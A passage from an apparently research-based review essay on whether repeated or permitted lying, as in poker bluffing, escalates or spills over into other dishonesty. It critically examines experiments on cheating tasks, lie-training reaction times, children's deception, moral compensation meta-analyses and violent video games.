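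The first experiment gives better evidence of real change. Students who ended up cheating continuously had at first cheated on 29.3% of tempting trials, not significantly more than the 23.2% among the others. Someone who cheated at random 29% of the time would end with five false answers in a row only about 0.2% of the time (0.293^5). Chance can't account for 19 such people out of 36, especially as their runs lasted well over half the round on average, so some students evidently adopted a new strategy partway through.

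Ariely co-authored the retracted paper on signing forms, which is a reason to want independent checks of these results. Reeck and Ariely have posted the data and analysis code for their three experiments, so others can check the results.

### When the reward for lying disappeared

If constant cheating had become a habit, it should have continued for a while after it stopped paying. The second experiment partly tested this. After the first paid round, the 78 students learned that there would be another and that they could keep the unequal rates or switch to 2.5 cents for either answer.

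Equal pay was financially worse for everyone. It paid exactly $2.50, while under the old rates an honest and accurate student would earn $3.20 and a constant cheater $5.00. Even so, 56.4% of students chose it, including 68.1% of those who had been fairly honest and a third of the continuous cheaters. Among those who switched, the bias towards the formerly better-paid side disappeared, with the largest drop among the former continuous cheaters. Among students who kept the unequal rates, the bias grew by about 11 percentage points.

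This counts against the idea that a hundred trials of cheating had made false answers automatic. The students who switched could stop as soon as lying no longer paid, which suggests that their cheating depended on the incentive. Incentives also mattered in the penny-jar data, where a person could meet Reeck and Ariely's definition in one block and not in another, depending on whom the lies paid.

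The test is limited because only five continuous cheaters chose equal pay, and people who give up money to escape temptation may differ from those who don't. Equal pay also removed any reason to lie, whereas a poker player filling in an expense claim still has $15 to gain. The experiment did not test the more relevant question of whether former cheaters would be honest when a new kind of lie could earn them money.

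The third experiment came slightly closer to spillover by asking participants about taking a ream of copier paper from work. Continuous cheaters judged the theft much as other participants did, but expected to feel less ashamed if they did it themselves, a moderate difference of about 0.6 standard deviations (p = 0.022). They also rated their own performance in the dots task as less ethical than the others rated theirs, so they had not simply redefined cheating as acceptable.

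Emotional adaptation or moral disengagement would lower expected shame if it spread beyond the task. But the participants answered these questions only once, after the task, so the difference could be a selection effect. People who feel little shame about taking office supplies may be more willing to cheat at dots. The shame question was also the only one about the paper on which the groups differed, and with several questions, one difference may appear by chance.

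A fairer comparison is between the two display groups, because Reeck and Ariely assigned those at random. The groups gave similar answers about the paper, even though the earnings display raised the share of continuous cheaters by about 35 percentage points. This result is not strong evidence against spillover either. If continuous cheating lowered expected shame by 0.6 standard deviations, average shame in the earnings-display group would fall by only about 0.2 standard deviations, too little to detect reliably with 79 people.

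### Studies in which lying did not grow

*Cognitive load promotes honesty* reports three experiments in which people privately rolled a die many times while remembering strings of letters. In the first, 40 participants believed that higher reports earned them more. Honest reports would average 3.5, but theirs averaged 3.82 in the first half and 3.70 in the second. The fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.052), but the estimate is precise enough to almost rule out an increase.

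The researchers ran a second experiment to test whether the payment rule explained this decline. They told 46 people that every roll would count towards their pay in one half and only one random roll would count in the other. They expected lying to fall when every roll counted and to stay level when only one did, but reports rose slightly between blocks under both rules. Neither the rise nor the difference between the rules was significant. A third experiment with 66 people also found no significant change. The letter task may have hidden some escalation, because remembering the strings could have become more tiring over time and left people with less capacity for lying.

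In a later set of studies, how students were paid seemed to affect how their lying changed over time. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?*, asked students to roll an on-screen die as often as they liked in each of 20 rounds and write down only the first result. The students believed the program kept only the last roll, but it recorded the first, so the researchers could identify every lie. Lying increased over the rounds among 38 students whose pay depended on one random round, but rose and then fell among another 38 who were paid for every round.

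The rise and fall in the second group is less certain than it seems, because the researchers assumed that the lying rate was zero before the first round and forced their curves to start there. A quadratic curve forced to start at zero tends to rise and then level off or fall even if people lie at the same rate in all 20 rounds. A separate analysis without these curves still found that the pattern over rounds differed between the payment rules.

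In two further studies, all the students were paid for every round, but some also received a generous basic payment. Those with little or no basic pay lied more as the task went on. In the first of these studies, a trend line based on that group's average for each round rises from about 11% of students lying in round 1 to 22% in round 20. The line for the better-paid group falls from about 9% to 6%. When Wu and colleagues analysed individual students, the difference in trend between the groups was not significant in this study (p = 0.486), but it was in the second.

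If these trends are real, they suggest that people lie until they feel they have earned enough. A general weakening of moral restraint would not easily explain this, because it should affect satisfied and dissatisfied people alike. This form of escalation is also less worrying for the poker player, because winning at cards would then reduce the temptation to overclaim.

Timing can also make lying appear to escalate. In research by Effron and colleagues, as summarised by Wu and colleagues, people who were paid for every one of 20 rounds lied much more in the final round, but their lying did not grow steadily. Reeck and Ariely report that the most likely explanation was that people wanted to avoid regretting a missed last chance. Any study that judges escalation by behaviour at the end of a task may pick up some of this effect.

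### More harmful lies

People might also escalate by continuing to lie as the harm grows, even if they don't lie more often. Taguchi, Miwa and Yamamoto (2022), in *The Effect of Escalating Lies on Business Ethics*, tested this with a repeated sender-receiver game. The sender saw the result of a die roll and told the receiver a number. If the receiver picked the true number, both earned 300 points. If not, the sender earned 500, and the receiver's payoff went from 300 at first, when the lie did no harm, to 100 by the last round.

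For 22 senders, the harm from lying increased gradually over five rounds. Another 22 played only the harmless round and the most harmful one. In both groups, 86% lied in the harmless round. In the most harmful round, 68% of the gradual group and 59% of the two-round group lied. The drop in lying was statistically significant only in the two-round group, and Taguchi and colleagues conclude that the gradual increase in harm led senders to escalate.

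These figures don't support that conclusion well. Lying fell in both groups, and by the end they differed by only two liars (15 against 13). A significant fall in one group and a non-significant fall in the other do not show that the groups differ. A follow-up experiment tested another 44 senders, whose reward for lying rose over five rounds. The share who lied fell from 68% to 64% where the harm to the receiver was constant and remained at 59% where it grew. Many senders were evidently willing to keep lying as the harm increased. But most of them had lied from the start, so the experiments are better evidence that lying persists than that it grows.

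### Lying with a partner

The largest body of data on lying over time comes from people who lie together. *Collaborative Dishonesty*, a meta-analysis by Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021), examined a game in which one person privately rolls a die and reports the number, then a partner rolls a die and reports a number. If the reports match, both people earn money, and higher matching numbers pay more. Honest pairs would match about 17% of the time, but the average across 32 experimental groups containing 2,716 people was 52%.

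Lying increased slowly over the game. The first player's report rose by 0.009 per round, or less than 0.2 over 20 rounds. For a second player who starts by reporting a match half the time, the estimated trend would raise that rate to about 56% by round 20. The sample was large enough to clearly distinguish even these small changes from chance.

Players also copied each other. When the first player reported a six in every round, 68% of second players claimed a match in every round, compared with 26% otherwise. Pairs whose first player reported a six in the opening round went on to earn far more than other pairs, which suggests that many of the heaviest liars did not build up to it gradually. Pairs saw their earnings after each round, so some of the growth in lying may have come from players learning that their partner was willing to cheat.

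Du, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative Settings Increase Dishonesty*, compared pairs with people playing alone. They hid a small camera in each dice box to record every true result. Thirty pairs played 45 rounds face to face, and 27 people played alone, rolling twice and earning money if they reported the same number both times. In the pairs, the number of people who lied rose over the rounds in both roles, but there was no significant trend among the solo players.

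The solo players had the same reward, number of rounds and apparent privacy, so repetition alone was not enough to produce a clear increase in lying. Du and colleagues suggest that partners came to trust each other and could each justify lying as a way to help the other. However, the solo group was small and only about a third of its members ever lied, so the study could have missed a modest upward trend.

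These results suggest that colleagues may lead people who deceive professionally to lie more over time. An undercover officer and teammates who lie to suspects may influence each other as the members of these pairs did. The results are less relevant to a poker player, who bluffs alone against opponents.

### Learning that lying is safe

In all these experiments, people faced the same sort of temptation in the same task throughout. As with the penny jars, lying may have grown because people became more confident of getting away with it, rather than because their morals changed.

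A calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a participant in the dots task thinks there is an even chance that the program checks answers, and that each lie would have a one-in-five chance of triggering a warning if it does. The first lie then seems to carry a 10% risk. After ten lies without a warning, the participant should think there is only about a 10% chance that the program checks, so the next lie carries a risk of about 2%. Lying would become more attractive even if the participant felt just as guilty about it and had found no new excuse.

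Welsh and colleagues also prevented cheating by having people think about risks and bad outcomes just before an opportunity to cheat. This fits the idea that participants had been cheating because it had come to seem safe. But the reminder of danger may also have made them more careful about their own standards, so the result doesn't establish which explanation is right.

Learning is a weaker explanation where the lie is private from the start. Someone who rolls a die under a cup has little to learn about the risk of being caught, and the people who did this alone in the cognitive-load experiments did not lie more over time. But some students in Wu and colleagues' studies did lie more over time, although they believed that nobody could see their first roll. They may have doubted this at first, or become more comfortable with lying.

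The distinction matters for spillover because the two kinds of change should carry over to other tasks differently. Someone who learns that a dots program never flags false answers has learned nothing about whether a sponsor audits taxi fares, but a weaker sense of guilt or a ready excuse could affect behaviour in both settings. Reeck and Ariely acknowledge that their participants repeated one kind of cheating in close succession, and suggest that people may treat cheating in different tasks as isolated events. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give people who have lied repeatedly an unfamiliar task in which they must judge anew the risk of being caught.

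## Studies that train people to lie

In the escalation experiments, participants chose to lie when the instructions called for honesty. In other studies, researchers have told people to lie or taught them how, so the deception is permitted, as a poker player's bluffs are. Because the researchers assign the practice at random, a difference between the groups is unlikely to be a selection effect. But most of these experiments measure how well or how easily people lie, and hardly any measure whether they want to.

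### Why a lie takes longer than the truth

A study of offenders, *Psychopathic Traits and Their Relationship with the Cognitive Costs and Compulsive Nature*, uses a theory that breaks lying into four steps. The truth comes to mind automatically, and the liar then decides to lie, constructs a false answer and tries to look sincere. In most laboratory tests, the experimenter decides when people lie and a computer records the answers, so people don't have to decide to lie or try to look sincere. Even without those two steps, the offenders were much slower when lying and made nearly twice as many errors. The study had no comparison group of non-offenders, so it can't show whether offenders find lying easier than other people do.

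Researchers often measure the delay with the Sheffield lie test. Participants first truthfully answer questions about their day, such as whether they bought a newspaper. The questions then appear on a screen with "yes" and "no" in blue or yellow. One colour means they must answer truthfully and the other means they must lie. If someone takes 1.40 seconds to answer truthfully and 1.55 seconds to lie, the delay is 150 milliseconds. On some trials only the word "yes" or "no" appears, and participants must press the matching key whatever the colour. This stops them from reducing the task to a simple rule of swapping the keys.

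### Lying more often than telling the truth

In *The Ease of Lying*, Verschuere, Spruyt and colleagues (2011) tested whether the extra time it takes to lie depends on how often people lie. All 63 students lied on half of 72 test trials. They also completed 72 extra trials, mixed in with the test trials, on which one group always lied, another always told the truth and a control group did each half the time.

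On the test trials, the delay when lying was about half as long in the group that lied often as in the control group, and it was not statistically significant. The difference between the two groups was not significant either (p = 0.12). The clearest effect was in students who usually told the truth, who had a much longer delay when they lied than the control group did.

The extra time it takes to lie can shrink because lies became easier or because truths became harder, and the brain studies of frequent liars did not determine which. Across lies and truths combined, students who lied often were slower than the control group (p = 0.08). If their average time rose while the gap narrowed, their truthful answers must have been slower. They also made slightly more errors when telling the truth than when lying. Part of the effect therefore seems to come from honest answers becoming harder, at least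 while most trials called for a lie.

### Whether the gain reached other questions

These results came from trials mixed in with the practice. In *Learning to Lie*, Van Bockstaele, Verschuere and colleagues (2012) also tested students before and after the practice. They analysed data from 42 students, 14 in each group. During 540 practice trials, the frequent-lie group told 324 lies, the control group 216 and the frequent-truth group 108.

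The groups' instructions differed on only half of the questions, here called the training questions. During practice, the frequent-lie group always lied on these, the frequent-truth group never did, and the control group lied half the time. On the other half, the balanced questions, all groups lied and told the truth equally often throughout. If practice had made lying easier in general, the frequent-lie group should have had a shorter delay on the balanced questions even after practice ended. The table shows the average delay in milliseconds.

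| Group | Balanced questions: before | During practice | After | Training questions: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent lie | 222 | 53 | 180 | 111 | 24 |
| Control | 148 | 145 | 171 | 226 | 131 |
| Frequent truth | 163 | 239 | 127 | 189 | 269 |

The frequent-lie group's delay on the balanced questions fell to 53 milliseconds during practice and returned to 180 once lies and truths were equally common again. At that point the groups no longer differed significantly on these questions, though they still differed on the training questions. Van Bockstaele and colleagues concluded that practice made specific lies easier but did not change people's general tendency to answer truthfully first.

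The temporary drop may have had little to do with deception. When most trials require a lie, a lie usually follows another lie, and people respond faster when they repeat a task than when they switch. They also respond faster to common events than to rare ones. Participants may also have kept the goal of lying more firmly in mind than the goal of telling the truth. All three effects would disappear when lies and truths became equally common again.

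Even the lasting gain on the training questions is uncertain. The frequent-lie group's delay fell by 87 milliseconds, but the control group's fell by 95. The two groups started from different levels, and the change over time did not differ significantly between groups (p = 0.11). Only the frequent-truth group's delay rose. The error rates give better support, because their change over time did differ significantly between groups. Before practice, the frequent-lie group made about 4 percentage points more errors when lying than when telling the truth, and afterwards it made slightly fewer.

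The balanced questions are the closest these reaction-time studies come to testing transfer, but the test is limited because participants had seen the questions many times and were still lying by pressing a key in the same task. After practice, the average delay was 180 milliseconds in the frequent-lie group and 171 in the control group, but answers varied so much that the difference has a margin of error of about 170 milliseconds. Practice could therefore have removed most of the delay on these questions without the experiment detecting it.

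### Practising to beat the test

In *A Repeated Lie Becomes a Truth?* (Hu, Chen and Fu, 2012), participants practised with a stated aim. The 48 participants saw their own name, birth date and hometown, and details that belonged to nobody they knew. In the honest block, they pressed "self" for their own details and "other" for the rest. In the deceptive block, they swapped the two responses, as if hiding their identity.

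The researchers then told two of the three groups that slow, inaccurate answers could expose a liar, and asked them to answer faster and more accurately. One of these groups went straight to a second test, and its delay fell from 112 to 63 milliseconds. The other first practised 270 lies, and its delay fell from 109 to 16 milliseconds, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The third group, a control that did an unrelated visual task between tests, showed no significant change in delay.

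The group that practised also became faster overall. Since the gap shrank too, lies must have become quicker, so slower truths can't explain the result. The instruction alone accounted for perhaps half of the improvement, which suggests that effort matters as well as repetition. But Hu and colleagues tested people on the same six details they had practised, so the experiment can't show whether they would also lie faster about anything else.

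Practice does not always shorten the delay. Van Bockstaele and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which practice had no effect, and another in which it reduced errors but not response times. Participants in both had switched between lying and telling the truth, so practice at one may have cancelled the effect of practice at the other. According to *Assessing the impact of previous experience on lie effects through a transfer*, a later study of the same problem, no experiment had found that people became faster at lying than at telling the truth.

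### Ease and willingness

People who find lying easier won't necessarily lie more. The poker player's expense claim takes several minutes to fill in, so saving a tenth of a second on the false figure would not make lying more attractive. Ease might matter more in conversation, where hesitation can give a liar away. But the lies practised in these experiments were answers to particular questions, such as a rehearsed false name, and the player would need a new lie about the taxi.

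The experiments also lack most of what might discourage someone from lying. A coloured label told participants when to lie, nobody believed the false answers, and nobody lost anything. In Garrett and colleagues' penny-jar task, by contrast, people chose how much to mislead someone who seemed to trust them. Van Bockstaele and colleagues acknowledge that their questions had little emotional content and that the results might differ if people had something to gain or lose. Lying in these experiments may cause no discomfort, so someone could do it hundreds of times without becoming less uncomfortable about deceiving a real person.

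### Teaching children who don't yet lie

Researchers can run a cleaner test with very young children, because they can find some who never deceive in a game and then train them. Ding and colleagues (2015), in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, taught such children theory of mind rather than lying itself. Theory of mind is the understanding that other people have their own thoughts and beliefs.

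The researchers first had children play a game in which each child hid a sweet under one of two cups while an adult's eyes were closed. The adult then asked where it was and looked under the cup the child indicated, so the child could keep the sweet only by pointing to the wrong one. The researchers then selected 42 children, aged about three, who had told the truth in all ten rounds.

Six sessions followed, one every other day. In one exercise, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*, children saw a pencil box, learned that it held something other than pencils, and had to work out what a person who had not looked inside would expect. Children randomly assigned to a control group worked on tasks about quantities instead.

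When the children played the hiding game again, those who had learned about beliefs lied in about six rounds out of ten, compared with fewer than two for the control group, according to the psychologist Tania Lombrozo's article *Is Your 4-Year-Old A Liar?* (South Carolina Public Radio, 2015). The difference remained about a month later.

The most likely explanation is that the children had wanted the sweets all along and learned from the training how to get them. Lombrozo notes that they were dismayed when they lost the sweet by answering truthfully. Nothing in the reported exercises encouraged them to value honesty less. But the pencil box may also have made tricks seem acceptable, since an adult had just used it to play a small trick on them.

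In a later study, *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021) tested 97 Chinese children three times, about four months apart, starting at an average age of just under four. The children's understanding of false beliefs did not predict how their lying developed, but their understanding that people want different things, their knowledge of who has access to which information and their ability to hold back a response did. These children were older than those in the training study, and many may already have had the understanding that the younger ones lacked.

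### Learning by playing

Children can also learn to deceive without being taught. In *Young children discover how to deceive in 10 days* (2018), children with an average age of 34.7 months played ten rounds of a similar game on each of ten days. At first they showed little or no ability to deceive. By the tenth day, most had worked out that a false answer won the treat and were using it systematically. These children were early, since most begin to work out how to deceive at around three and a half, according to *Watching Children Learn How to Lie*, an account by one of the researchers in Neuroscience News.

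The children practised deception for a reward, as poker players do, and their deception clearly increased. But the increase occurred in the game that rewarded it. The children had learned that deception helped them win, and they could have learned this without becoming more inclined to deceive a parent about a broken cup.

In another experiment, 42 children played a game over four days in which they hid a treat in one hand and told an adult where to look. Their average age was 40 months, and none had shown any ability to deceive. Adults taught a randomly chosen group how to mislead their opponent, while the control group played without this help. Neuroscience News' *Learning to Lie Has Cognitive Benefits* reports that the taught children improved on tests of self-control and theory of mind. Kang Lee, one of the researchers, said that teaching children to lie would not be a good idea but that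 letting them play such games was "not a bad idea".

Lee's reassurance is based on cognitive tests, and the reported outcomes don't include honesty in any other setting. The cognitive gains could make children more or less honest, because self-control helps a child to hold back the truth but also to resist a forbidden treat.

One experiment did look for effects outside the deception training. *Training young children in strategic deception promotes epistemic vigilance* (2022) randomly assigned 80 three-year-olds in Singapore to learn either how to deceive or how quantities stay the same when their appearance changes. Children who had learned to deceive were better at resisting a misleading person who gave objects the wrong names, but no better when the task involved someone pointing to where an object was. Training in deception can therefore affect behaviour in some other tasks. The effect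 here was greater caution about other people's claims, and the experiment is not evidence that the children became less truthful themselves.

### When an adult says lying is allowed

Children may not see deception as permissible in the hiding game, although the game seems to allow it, as poker does. In *The Permission Paradox*, Tan, Ding and Heyman (2026) expected children to deceive more if an adult explicitly allowed it. In three studies with 279 Singaporean children aged three to six, an experimenter told some of them that giving a wrong answer is usually bad, but that the rules of this game permitted it. The others heard nothing about permission.

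Hedrih (2026), in *Children are less likely to use deception after being given permission*, describes uneven evidence that children deceive less when they have permission to do so. The effect appeared in the first study, with 124 children. In the second, with 99, the researchers found no significant difference in their planned analysis, and found one only when they accounted for how often each child had lied in practice rounds. They preregistered that analysis for the third study, with 56 children, and found the effect again. Children in both groups still lied in 60% to 80% of rounds.

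The researchers suggest that the word "bad" reminded children that lying is wrong, or that children suspected a hidden test of honesty. Hedrih suggests instead that children thought the adult now expected a lie, so they told the truth as a double bluff. This explanation fits the game poorly, because the adult always looked under the cup that the child indicated. A truthful answer therefore lost every time, and the children could have noticed this in the practice rounds.

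If moral concern explains the result, at least young children still feel that concern when a rule permits deception. That would weaken one reason for expecting no spillover, which is that permitted lies cause no discomfort for people to adapt to. It would also mean that Carr's separation of game and private life is less secure in childhood than his poker analogy assumes. But adults who choose to play poker have had years to learn its conventions, and a single sentence from an experimenter may not have the same effect as a rule that every player already accepts.

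### The missing test with adults

None of these training experiments taught adults to deceive and then gave them an unprompted chance to be dishonest. Hu and colleagues could easily have added one by asking participants who had practised their 270 lies to flip a coin in private and report the result for money, alongside people who had practised equally fast truthful answers. But with 16 people in each group and one flip each, the groups' rates of lying would have had to differ by roughly 68 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance.

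For children, the equivalent would be a question asked outside any game, such as whether they had peeked at a forbidden toy. Researchers would need to ask trained and untrained children who had the same opportunity to peek and, as in the ideal study, separately test how well each child could deceive.

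## Experiments on carry-over from one task or game to another

Social psychologists have run many experiments that test how a first task affects behaviour in a second. These come closer than the training studies to testing whether bluffing at cards makes people more likely to falsify an expense claim. Few of the first tasks involve permitted deception, so their relevance to bluffing depends on why one act affects the next.

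### One bad act, then another choice

In these experiments, researchers randomly assign some participants to do something wrong, or to recall or imagine doing it, and others to do something neutral. Everyone then has a chance to behave well or badly in another way. In a 1969 experiment by Carlsmith and Gross, participants who believed they had given another person painful electric shocks were later more likely to volunteer for an environmental campaign than participants who did not believe they had hurt anyone.

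That result is an example of moral compensation, in which one bad act makes a later good act more likely. Bok's argument about lying predicts the opposite effect, negative consistency, in which one bad act makes another more likely. Psychologists explain compensation with the idea of moral credits, which is that people keep rough track of how good they have been and want to make up for a bad act. They explain negative consistency with self-perception theory, which holds that people infer what they are like from what they have done, so someone who has just cheated may see themselves as dishonest and cheat again.

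Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, pooled 132 comparisons of this kind, with 14,443 participants. They measured each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. The overall average was 0.23, where a positive value means that people behaved better after a bad act than the control group did. If half of a control group agreed to help a charity, an effect of that size would mean that about 61% of people agreed after a bad act.

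The table shows how the average varied with the design. A few comparisons did not fit every classification.

| Feature of the experiment | Comparisons | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later act was good, such as volunteering | 113 | 0.27 | 0.18 to 0.37 |
| Later act was bad, such as cheating | 18 | −0.02 | −0.28 to 0.24 |
| People performed the first act | 84 | 0.26 | 0.14 to 0.39 |
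| People recalled it | 29 | 0.20 | 0.05 to 0.34 |
| People imagined it | 19 | 0.19 | 0.00 to 0.38 |
| Both acts in the same area of morality | 58 | 0.22 | 0.10 to 0.34 |
| Acts in different areas | 48 | 0.30 | 0.11 to 0.49 |
| First act did something wrong | 64 | 0.25 | 0.12 to 0.39 |
| First act failed to do something good | 43 | 0.27 | 0.11 to 0.44 |

Ferguson and colleagues found no reliable negative consistency under any of these conditions. Self-perception theory predicts negative consistency when people really perform the first act and when the two acts are similar, but the average effects in both kinds of experiment point towards compensation.

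The 18 comparisons that measured a later bad act are the most relevant, because padding an expense claim is a bad act. Their average is close to zero but imprecise. If 20% of losers in a control group would lie about a coin flip, the interval is consistent with anywhere from none to nearly half lying after an earlier bad act. At most 18 of the 132 comparisons had people do something bad and then measured another bad act. The number is probably smaller, because some experiments on later cheating asked people to recall a bad act instead.

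The effects also varied widely between experiments. Ferguson and colleagues estimated that the true effects on later bad acts have a standard deviation of 0.44. If those effects follow a bell curve, about a third of situations would increase bad behaviour by 0.2 or more, and nearly a third would reduce it by at least that much. Real spillover can therefore still occur in some situations even if the average effect is near zero.

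Research by Cornelissen and colleagues, which Ferguson and colleagues describe, suggests that results may vary partly because the way people think about a past act can matter as much as the act itself. Participants recalled something unethical they had done. Those who thought about it in terms of abstract moral values later cheated more and gave away less money than people who had recalled something neutral. Those who thought about its immediate consequences cheated less and gave away more.

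### How solid the compensation effect is

The evidence for moral compensation is weaker than the averages suggest. Ferguson and colleagues applied two corrections for unpublished results. One lowered the overall average from 0.23 to −0.08 and the other to 0.10, and neither figure differs reliably from zero. The same was true when they included only later good acts. They think the published effects are too large, but they do not conclude that the effect is zero, because both corrections can go too far when experiments are small and their results vary widely.

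Some of the compensation also has little to do with making amends. The meta-analysis includes experiments in which someone asks for a large favour, such as a big commitment to a charity, and then for a smaller one. People who have refused the first request are more likely to agree to the second. Ferguson and colleagues count the refusal as a bad act because the person has failed to help. But people may agree to the second request because the asker seems to have compromised or because the request looks small after the first, and neither reason would apply to someone who has just told a lie.

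An undercover officer who thinks of lying to a suspect as a good deed might then feel entitled to a small lapse elsewhere, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. In a separate analysis of 217 comparisons, Ferguson and colleagues found that people behaved somewhat worse after a good act when the later choice was whether to do something bad, such as cheat (g = 0.25). However, one correction for unpublished results reduced the effect to 0.004. In a well-known 2010 study, Mazar and Zhong reported that people cheated more after behaving in an environmentally friendly way, but Urban and colleagues failed to replicate the result in 2019.

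People who bluff in a game where everyone accepts bluffing may see it as neither good nor bad. Ferguson and colleagues note that researchers tend to assume, without checking, that participants see the first task in moral terms. If a poker player sees bluffing as morally neutral, moral credits and self-perception theory both predict that it won't affect how honest the player is on a later expense claim.

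### Why lying can grow in one task without spreading

In the penny-jar and dots experiments, many people lied more as the task went on. These results can be compatible with the meta-analysis, partly because the tasks offered no way to make amends except by lying less. Someone might cheat at dots, feel bad, give to charity on the way out and cheat again the next day. Such moral compensation would not protect the poker player's sponsor, because a player who makes amends by being generous to others could still submit a padded claim.

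In *First You Get the Money, Then You Get the Power*, Johnson and Rogers (2023) tested whether people who cheat in a contest are more generous afterwards. They gave 192 students in Canada and the United Arab Emirates a test with 12 visual puzzles. A computer marked the test in some sessions, while in others the students marked their own and reported a score that nobody could check. Each student in the top half received 10 Canadian dollars or 50 dirhams and decided how much to share with a student from the bottom half.

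Some winners who had been able to cheat shared more than winners who had no chance to cheat. Those who cheated most shared significantly less than those who cheated a little. Johnson and Rogers suggest that some students were easing a conflict between their cheating and their view of themselves as honest, while others may not have cared. But when a computer did the marking, the winners were the students who were best at the puzzles. Self-marking also let students win by lying, so the two groups of winners may already have differed in generosity before the experiment. The researchers also had to rely on students' own admissions to judge how much each had cheated.

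Reeck and Ariely raised another possible explanation, that lying leads to more lying only when people face the same temptation again. Ferguson and colleagues' comparison of similar and different acts gives this little support, because people did not behave worse even when both acts came from the same area of morality (g = 0.22). But the test is loose, because two requests for help count as the same area even though they are much less alike than two trials of the dots task. Most of the later acts were also good ones, so the comparison is weak evidence about repeated cheating.

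Geraldes, Heinicke and Rosenkranz (2019), in *Lying in Two Dimensions and Moral Spillovers*, studied situations in which people can lie about two related things at once, such as income and expenses on a tax return. Participants reported two outcomes of a die-roll task. According to the abstract of the published version, *Lying in two dimensions*, they lied more about one outcome than the other. If telling one lie had simply removed the reluctance to tell another, they might have lied equally about both. They may instead have limited their total dishonesty, or kept one report modest to make the other more believable. Because participants told both lies at the same time, the experiment can't show whether one caused the other.

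Guilt might also explain the difference, if a single bad act causes guilt and repetition replaces guilt with habit. Ferguson and colleagues did not measure guilt, so they could not test this directly. They reasoned that guilt should make people compensate more for worse acts. People generally judge harming someone more harshly than failing to help, but the two kinds of act had almost the same effect (0.25 and 0.27). This is weak evidence against the guilt explanation, although refusing someone face to face may feel worse than imagining a harmful act.

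### Guilt after one game and after many

Video games let researchers have participants repeat a wrongful act many times without real victims. The game permits the act, as poker permits bluffing. In a study led by the communication researcher Matthew Grizzard, people who behaved badly in a game became more sensitive to the moral codes they had violated (University at Buffalo, *‘Bad’ video game behavior increases players’ moral sensitivity*, 2014). Grizzard suggested that guilt from the game might also make players behave better outside it. This resembles moral compensation, but greater sensitivity does not necessarily lead to better behaviour.

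In a later experiment, reported in *Repeated Play Reduces Video Games' Ability to Elicit Guilt* (Grizzard, Tamborini and colleagues, 2017), participants played versions of one violent game on four days and then a different violent game. Their guilt faded over the four days, and those who had become used to the first game also felt less guilt in the new one. The two studies support the idea that repetition matters, since people became more sensitive to bad behaviour after one session of it but less responsive after several.

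The second experiment is also some of the clearest evidence that emotional adaptation to a permitted act can carry over to a new setting, but that setting was another game. The University at Buffalo (2016) reported Grizzard's suggestion that experienced players may come to see games as artificial. A player who has learned that the victims are only pixels will feel less guilt in every violent game, but has no reason to feel less guilt about cheating a sponsor. HuffPost's *Media Violence and Desensitization Part 2* quotes the paper's warning that there is no evidence the effect extends to real-world behaviour.

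Poker differs from these games because the opponents are real and lose real money. Experienced players can't dismiss the losses as fictional, although they can reason that everyone at the table accepted the risk. If guilt fades because players come to see the act as harmless within its setting, the change shouldn't carry over to other settings. If the emotional response itself weakens, that could also affect lies told elsewhere. Results from the violent games can't distinguish between these explanations, because the second game was as fictional as the first.

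### Violent games and cheating

Another experiment did measure cheating after a game. In *Interactive Effect of Moral Disengagement and Violent Video Games*, Gabbiadini, Riva and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 172 high school students to play either a *Grand Theft Auto* game or a nonviolent one. The students were Italian, aged 13 to 19, and played for 35 minutes, according to Mind Hacks' *Do violent video games make teens ‘eat and cheat’ more?* (2013). The nonviolent games were pinball and golf.

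A bowl of chocolates stood by the computer, and the researchers weighed what was left as a measure of self-control. After the game, the students took a quiz to earn raffle tickets for prizes such as an iPad, and they could take more tickets than they had earned. They could also punish a supposed opponent with unpleasant noise through headphones. Students who had played *Grand Theft Auto* ate more chocolate, cheated more and were more aggressive. The effects were strongest among students who had scored high on a questionnaire about moral disengagement before playing.

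This comes close to the main question, since the students did wrong in a game that permitted it and then faced a real temptation to cheat. But the games differed in other ways too. *Grand Theft Auto* is probably more absorbing and exciting than pinball, and excitement could make teenagers more impulsive. The extra chocolate fits this explanation, because eating sweets from an open bowl isn't dishonest. A better comparison game would be equally fast and exciting but give players no reason to steal or harm anyone.

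The players' crimes in the game were mainly violence and theft, so even if the wrongdoing caused the extra cheating, the experiment did not test deception as a separate cause. The quiz also came right after 35 minutes of play, so we can't tell whether the effect would last until the next day, when any excitement from the game would have worn off. We would need to know this to judge whether playing poker professionally affects honesty in everyday life.

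### Habits from rules that reward them

Poker players also spend years under rules that reward bluffing, and behaviour rewarded in one setting might become a habit in others. Peysakhovich and Rand, in *Habits of Virtue* (2015), tested whether this happens with cooperation. Participants first played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, games in which each player does better in any one round by being selfish, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. The rules made cooperation worthwhile in the long run for some participants but not for others. Everyone then played one-shot games in which generosity brought no future reward.

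In a simple version, the chance of another round determines whether cooperating or refusing earns more. Suppose each player can pay £1 to give the other £3, and nobody will help a partner who has ever refused. If both always pay, each gains £2 a round. A player who refuses while the other pays gains £3 once and nothing afterwards. With a 90% chance of another round after each one, the game lasts ten rounds on average, so cooperating earns about £20. With a 10% chance, it lasts about 1.1 rounds and cooperating earns only £2.22, less than the £3 from refusing.

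Health Canal's *Good Habits Can Instill 'Habits of Virtue'* (2015) reports that rules encouraging cooperation led people to respond altruistically even in new contexts. Peysakhovich and Rand attribute this to people internalising behaviour that usually succeeds and carrying it over to situations where the original rules no longer apply. This challenges Carr's claim that people switch standards when they leave the game. If the same happens with deception, a person who has learned that bluffing usually works might start to mislead people elsewhere without much thought.

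It is uncertain whether these findings about cooperation apply to honesty, though. A player who refuses to cooperate does so openly, and someone can be selfish without lying. The first and second games were also similar, since both were anonymous exchanges of money in the same study. Participants may have carried over a belief about how other people in the study behave, rather than a habit. Someone who has just met many selfish partners might reasonably expect the next one to be selfish too. An expense claim has a different form and involves a different person, so a habit would have to generalise more broadly to affect it.

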